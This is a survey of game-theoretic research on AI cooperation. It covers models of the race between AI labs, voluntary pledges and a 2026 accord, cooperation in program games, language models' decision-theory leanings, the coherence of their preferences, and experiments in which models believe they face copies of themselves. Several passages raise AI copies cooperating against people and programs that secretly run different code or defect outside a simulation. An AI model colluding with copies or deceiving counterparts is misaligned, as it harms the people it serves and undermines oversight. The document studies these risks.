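Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab already counted all the hazard it created, removing the contest would close only the last 39%. The contest and the labs' failure to count all their hazard reinforce each other, so neither percentage alone measures the contest's importance. The average of the two percentages is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

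Gan calls these figures illustrative. He took the 18 months and the 75% from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for American regulation. He then chose κ to make the labs devote half their computing power to capability research. The contest term is large because he assumed that labs race this fast and the other causes could not explain that speed, so the calculation is not independent evidence that the prize drives real labs.

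The kind of voluntary pacing Fudenberg and Koh describe cannot occur in this model, because each lab chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so it cannot later reward a rival's restraint. If one lab alone adopts the common rule's share, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

Openness has a much stronger effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard its research added. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan points out that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

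### The pledges and the accord of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier", as Fortune (2026) reported. The statement asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and were not yet asking anyone to slow down. The statement describes strong competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

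Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced his company to pause model training. This is weak evidence for pacing, because a company that has lost control of its agents has reason to stop regardless of what its rivals do. A better test is whether a rival that catches up during a leader's pause then slows down too.

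In September, Amodei called publicly for pacing frontier AI development, and Altman and Hassabis soon expressed support. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to hosting embedded third-party evaluators and that Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden capabilities suggests that companies should share information, and they argue that evaluators inside a company could shorten the lag before rivals learn of its progress. The lag would shorten only if the evaluators could tell rivals or the public what they found, though evaluators who reported only to their host might still improve its safety.

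On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord calls for internal controls on models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan predicts that it will not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up.

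The accord could still reduce risk by increasing safety work. Suppose it led every lab in Gan's model to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The labs would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited speed. The accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so it might not make their progress more visible to rivals.

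### What nobody has measured

These models give different advice partly because nobody has measured their main inputs. Estimates of the hazard vary widely. Roussel and colleagues use 15% for the winner of a race, while Gan uses 75% and 25% and cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%. Fudenberg and Koh's firms need a different quantity, the risk per year at each distance above a safety threshold. There is also no accepted way to locate that threshold or measure how fast it is rising. In the two-year example, raising the hazard from 4% to 6% a year is enough to make pacing possible.

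How quickly developers can see rivals' progress is no better known. Companies know when they release their own models, but the relevant lag is how long a rival takes to detect that someone has broken an understanding to go slowly. At a hazard of 6%, pacing in the example would survive a lag of six months but not one of a year.

The value of winning is equally uncertain. Roussel and colleagues vary W without estimating it, and Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. Gan's κ implies that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Researchers could compare that figure with how often early leaders in AI have kept their customers, but past sales may be a poor guide to a contest to build AI that surpasses human scientists.

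## Which assumptions about the agents only real systems can check

The race models need numbers that nobody has measured, while the results on commitment, readable programs and bargaining depend more on how the AI systems work. The table lists what each result requires of the agents and what can happen if they don't meet those requirements.

| Result | What the agents must be like | What can happen otherwise |
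|---|---|---|
| Commitment races end in conflict | Each can bind itself permanently before it learns what the other has done, and cares only about consequences | If commitments lapse, the conflict becomes a delay. If agents care about fairness, their demands may be compatible |
| Exact copies cooperate | Each submits the same readable code, and that code controls its action | One extra space makes both defect |
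| Programs cooperate by proof | Each can read the code the other really runs and find short proofs about it | They defect against code they can't analyse, and an opponent that secretly runs different code can exploit them |
| Programs cooperate by simulation | Each can run the program it will face, and that program can't tell a simulation from the real game | An opponent cooperates in the simulation and defects in reality |
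| Similar agents cooperate | An agent that changes its policy also changes the similarity signal | If the signal never changes, only the equilibria of the base game remain |
| Conditional disclosure prevents war | Each can prove its private information and bind itself not to misuse the other's | A strong agent may fight rather than reveal a weakness |
| Safe Pareto improvements limit the damage from clashing demands | Each can verify that the other would have made the same demands anyway | Agents demand more and may end up worse off |
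| Developers race or slow down together | Each firm or state acts as one decision-maker and knows the payoffs and risks | Internal disputes or different estimates of the risk change the game |

Most of these results also assume that each player maximises expected utility and has fixed goals. In a program game, the assumption about maximising utility applies to whoever chooses the program. The program DupocBot, for example, has no preferences and only searches for a proof. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this framework requires the designers to be rational and leaves open how an agent should learn or reason. If an AI system chooses the program, that system has to be rational instead.

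The assumption that goals stay fixed matters most for deals that have to last. In the earlier example with a strong B, war was worth 50 to B, so a share of 52 kept the peace. If retraining later made B care half as much about the costs of war, war would be worth 55 to B, and it would do better to fight.

The models of races between developers include very little about how AI is built. Enmity, the number of teams, the value of winning and the speed at which rivals notice each other's progress all describe firms and states. The design of the AI matters mainly through the risk of disaster, which the models treat as given. The design would matter more if developers let AI systems decide how fast to go, so the experiments with language models in the race game are relevant.

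### What can be changed on paper

Theorists can often test an assumption by replacing it with a weaker one and proving the result again. They have done this by letting commitments lapse, limiting the length of proofs, hiding part of each program and adding luck to the race.

Kundu and colleagues did it for an assumption built into the Nash equilibrium, that when one player considers a change of strategy, the others keep theirs. They suppose instead that the other player makes the same change with probability b. In a symmetric game with two players, a shared strategy s is then an equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

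u(s, s) ≥ b × u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) × u(s′, s),

where u is a player's payoff from its own strategy, written first, and the other's. When b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash condition. When b is 1, the players are exact copies, and they must choose whichever shared strategy pays best.

In one Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and an agent that exploits a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose each agent believes that if it switches its move, the other will switch too with probability b. When both cooperate, an agent that switches to defecting expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3, or 3 − 2b, which is more than 2 if b is below one half. When both defect, an agent that switches to cooperating expects 2b, which is more than 1 if b is above one half. So mutual defection is the only equilibrium when b is below one half, and mutual cooperation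 is the only one when b is above it.

Kundu and colleagues also proved a limit on how much players can lose when they are similar but not identical. With n players, any such equilibrium gives each player at least what it would get from the best shared strategy, minus a fraction 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the gap between that player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. When b is 0.95, the fraction is 5% for two players and 37% for ten, so the guarantee is much weaker in large groups.

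These proofs hold for every value of b, but they can't show what b is for two particular AI systems, or whether the systems reason this way. An agent that follows causal decision theory would defect in this game whatever the value of b.

A proof also can't establish whether the code a system discloses controls it, whether the system recognises simulations, or whether its developer can retrain it out of a commitment. The theorem on undetectable deviations establishes what follows if a player can secretly change its program, but somebody has to examine a real system to find out whether that system can.

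### How language models reason about decision theory

Philosophers often compare decision theories using Newcomb's problem, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes along with several variants. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone.

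If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 whatever the first contains. The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy has the same structure, and cooperating corresponds to taking one box.

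DTBench, a test of how language models reason about such problems, contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, 407 of them test capability and have correct answers. They ask, for example, what a given theory recommends in a given case. Random guessing scores 40% on these, and the test's creators believe a perfect reasoner would score close to 100%. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model would recommend taking one box, and have no correct answers. Separating the two kinds of question matters because a model can know what causal decision theory recommends and still reject it.

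More capable models tend to prefer the evidential answers. Kundu and colleagues credit Oesterheld and his co-authors with establishing this pattern in 2025, and report that Anthropic also found it when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7. If the trend continues and models act on this preference, copies of an advanced system may be more likely to cooperate with each other. That could be bad for people if the copies cooperated against them.

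However, a model's answers to philosophical questions may predict its behaviour poorly. In the experiments with similarity scores, Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the researchers told them only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the score as measuring difference instead of similarity. A consistent evidential reasoner would respond to what the score revealed about the other player, regardless of the prompt's wording.

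Kundu and colleagues also had another language model search the players' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising the player's own payoff was important for every model, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. As the similarity score rose, the players more often reasoned that similar players will choose alike, in up to 96% of cases. This suggests the models cooperated largely because they thought it was in their own interest, as the theory assumes, but written reasoning may not reveal what produced a choice.

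Training could also change these dispositions. Suppose a developer plays many runs of one model against each other in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma and reinforces those that score above average. If 60% of the runs cooperate, a cooperating run averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, while a defecting run averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though every run comes from the same model and they would all do better if they all cooperated than if they all defected. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that agents don't necessarily correct their attitudes to decision theory over time, so the attitudes of early systems might affect whether later systems have reason to use safe Pareto improvements.

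Even a reliable measure of these attitudes would not cover how an agent judges the chance that it is running in a simulation. Philosophers disagree about how to make that judgment. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of an AI system that half of all households install on one device and the other half install on two. One view is that each copy should think it has a 1/2 chance of being alone in its household, because half the households have only one copy. Another is that the chance is 1/3, because only a third of the copies are alone.

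Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that, to a first approximation, agents decide well if they combine the answer 1/3 with causal decision theory, or the answer 1/2 with evidential decision theory. So to predict what a model will do when it may be in a simulation, researchers would need to know both how it assigns these probabilities and which decision theory it favours.

### Do models have coherent preferences?

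An agent can maximise expected utility only if its preferences are consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) sets out the standard conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two outcomes, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. Researchers can then assign higher numbers to the outcomes it prefers. An expected-utility maximiser must also value each gamble at its expected utility.

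The bargaining results lose their meaning without this consistency. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, C to A, and B to C. Replacing B with A, then A with C, then C with B is an improvement for the agent at every step, yet it ends up back at B. Nobody can say whether a safe Pareto improvement leaves such an agent better off.

*Utility Engineering* argued that language models have coherent preferences, which become more coherent as models grow. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method with seven models and outcomes from four areas: religion, animals, countries and policy. It fitted a utility ranking to some of each model's choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every model in every area. But as the paper's title suggests, a preference a model states in such a test may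 not motivate it elsewhere.

A good fit can also be less impressive than it sounds. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model has to answer with a single token (the unit of text it produces), the way it selects that token is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice. The score the model gives each option plays the role of utility, so some utility function always fits its choices from a single menu of options. For game theory, it matters whether the same function still predicts the model's choices when the menu or the wording changes.

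In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by taking statements from the earlier study and writing seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. One such "ladder" might run from protecting a small part of a forest to protecting all of it. They discarded ladders whose order was doubtful, which left 100. They then asked models to choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same statement.

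Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of these comparisons kept the whole ladder in order. The highest figure was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. But when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average.

Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 kept 41.3% of its ladders in order, compared with 54.1% for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.6% and 74.3%. Coherence also varied widely by subject. With reasoning, the models kept 89% of ladders about life and species in order, but only 39% of those about personal freedom and 43% of those about religion.

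This is consistent with the finding that a single ranking predicts about 94% of choices, because a ladder fails the test if even one step is reversed. If each of the six steps independently had a 94% chance of being in the right order, only about 69% of ladders would be fully ordered. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that their test is strict, and they found that the models' choices usually followed the ladders' general direction.

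A model can also score high on this test without ranking the versions correctly. If it always chose the ladder statement, however good or bad the version, its win rate would never fall and it would pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score partly because its average win rate changed little from the bottom of the ladder to the top.

Both sets of results suggest that current models' preferences are roughly consistent, especially on uncontroversial subjects, but less consistent than the theorems assume. Theorists could work out how much inconsistency each theorem can tolerate. Bargaining may be a hard case because the two sides often have to compare options that are almost equally good.

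### Models that think they are playing themselves

Several theoretical results depend on whether an agent treats a copy of itself differently from a stranger. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this with a game in which two models each received 10 points in every round and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally. A model got back only 0.8 of each point it contributed, so it did better in that round by keeping the point. But if both models contributed everything, each got 16 points instead of 10.

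Each game lasted 20 rounds. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In half the games, the researchers told each model only that it was facing another AI agent. In the other half, they falsely told each model that it was playing itself. They also instructed each model either to put the common good first or to maximise its own points, or gave it only the rules. They ran 100 games for each combination of instructions.

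When both models were told to serve the common good, believing that they were playing against themselves lowered their contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points per round. When both were told to be selfish, the results table shows that the same belief raised contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points, although one sentence in the paper says that they fell. Evidential reasoning would predict the increase, since a copy would probably match a selfish player's contribution. The decrease among the cooperative models is harder to explain.

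Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the rules every round and asking for the models' reasoning. The effect in both pairings shrank to less than 0.7 points, and its direction varied between models. The large differences in the first version may have depended more on how the researchers presented the game than on any consistent tendency to treat copies differently. The game is also a weak test of the one-shot theory because it had 20 rounds, so the models could have cooperated to encourage cooperation in later rounds.

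None of these experiments tested whether a model keeps a commitment when it would gain by breaking it, which matters for commitment races and safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an AI system could make a credible commitment by deploying a second agent bound to instructions that others can inspect. To test this, researchers would have to give the second agent a good reason to break its instructions and see whether it still followed them.

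### Should researchers start with theory or with experiments?

Conitzer and Oesterheld accept that researchers can study cooperation between AI systems through experiments or by observing people, but they argue that game theory is the most natural foundation. One advantage is that it can expose a problem before anyone builds a system that has it. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version of the Traveler's Dilemma, for instance, the agents' goals look almost right but the service is as bad as possible. A developer who tested each agent's goals separately could easily miss this.

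A theorem also applies to every system that meets its conditions, including systems that don't exist yet. For example, a short proof shows that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is impossible for all agents whose deviations can't be detected, which no amount of testing on current models could establish.

Theory is also unlikely to make AI more capable, though this is less clear when researchers use AI to help them. The Center on Long-Term Risk is developing a benchmark of how well models do research on safe Pareto improvements. It plans to keep the benchmark private for now, partly because AI companies could use it to train models to be better at general conceptual reasoning.

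The main objection is that the agents in the theorems may not resemble anything developers build. A theorem may establish that a cooperative equilibrium exists even if real learning systems would never reach it. Conitzer and Oesterheld themselves cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection in program games that have cooperative equilibria.

Even a small error in an assumption can lead a theorist to predict the opposite of what would happen. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players hear about defections through a social network. As the assumed conditions gradually worsen, the largest group that can sustain cooperation suddenly drops from everyone to nobody.

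Critics of pure theory also object that evidence from the world doesn't correct it. Checking a proof more carefully can uncover some mistakes, such as the one Duclaux and colleagues found about DIMCID, but it can't show that the proof's assumptions describe the wrong kind of agent. Experiments can sometimes show this. The evolutionary model of the AI race predicted that people would respond strongly to a higher risk of disaster, but the participants in the race game did not.

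Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* argued that many of the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems close to human ability, so researchers would need access to such systems to make progress. It also recognised that building them for safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. This argument challenges experiments on weaker models as well as theory. If serious bargaining failures appear only in more advanced systems, tests on today's models may not find them.

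The Center on Long-Term Risk's plan of April 2026 combines the two approaches. The researchers intend to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, or fail to suggest such improvements when these would clearly help. They will also check whether models misunderstand the idea, reason badly about the other side's incentives, or are too confident about questions that experts still dispute. They will begin with conversations, then move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents, and then to more realistic simulated conflicts.

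They plan to look for narrow, unmistakable errors instead of judging how models bargain in general. One reason is that a broad attempt to make models more careful could backfire, for example by delaying commitments that would have made safe Pareto improvements possible. They would share their findings with safety teams at AI companies and test whether giving models good material on the subject is enough to improve their answers.

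The Center on Long-Term Risk has doubts about how much these tests will reveal. Clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and the researchers don't know how well evidence from current models will apply to later ones. They still expect to benefit from improving the tests over time, and think concrete examples will help them work with AI companies. If the results are less useful than they hope, they plan to put more effort into theory and preparing AI systems to help with it.
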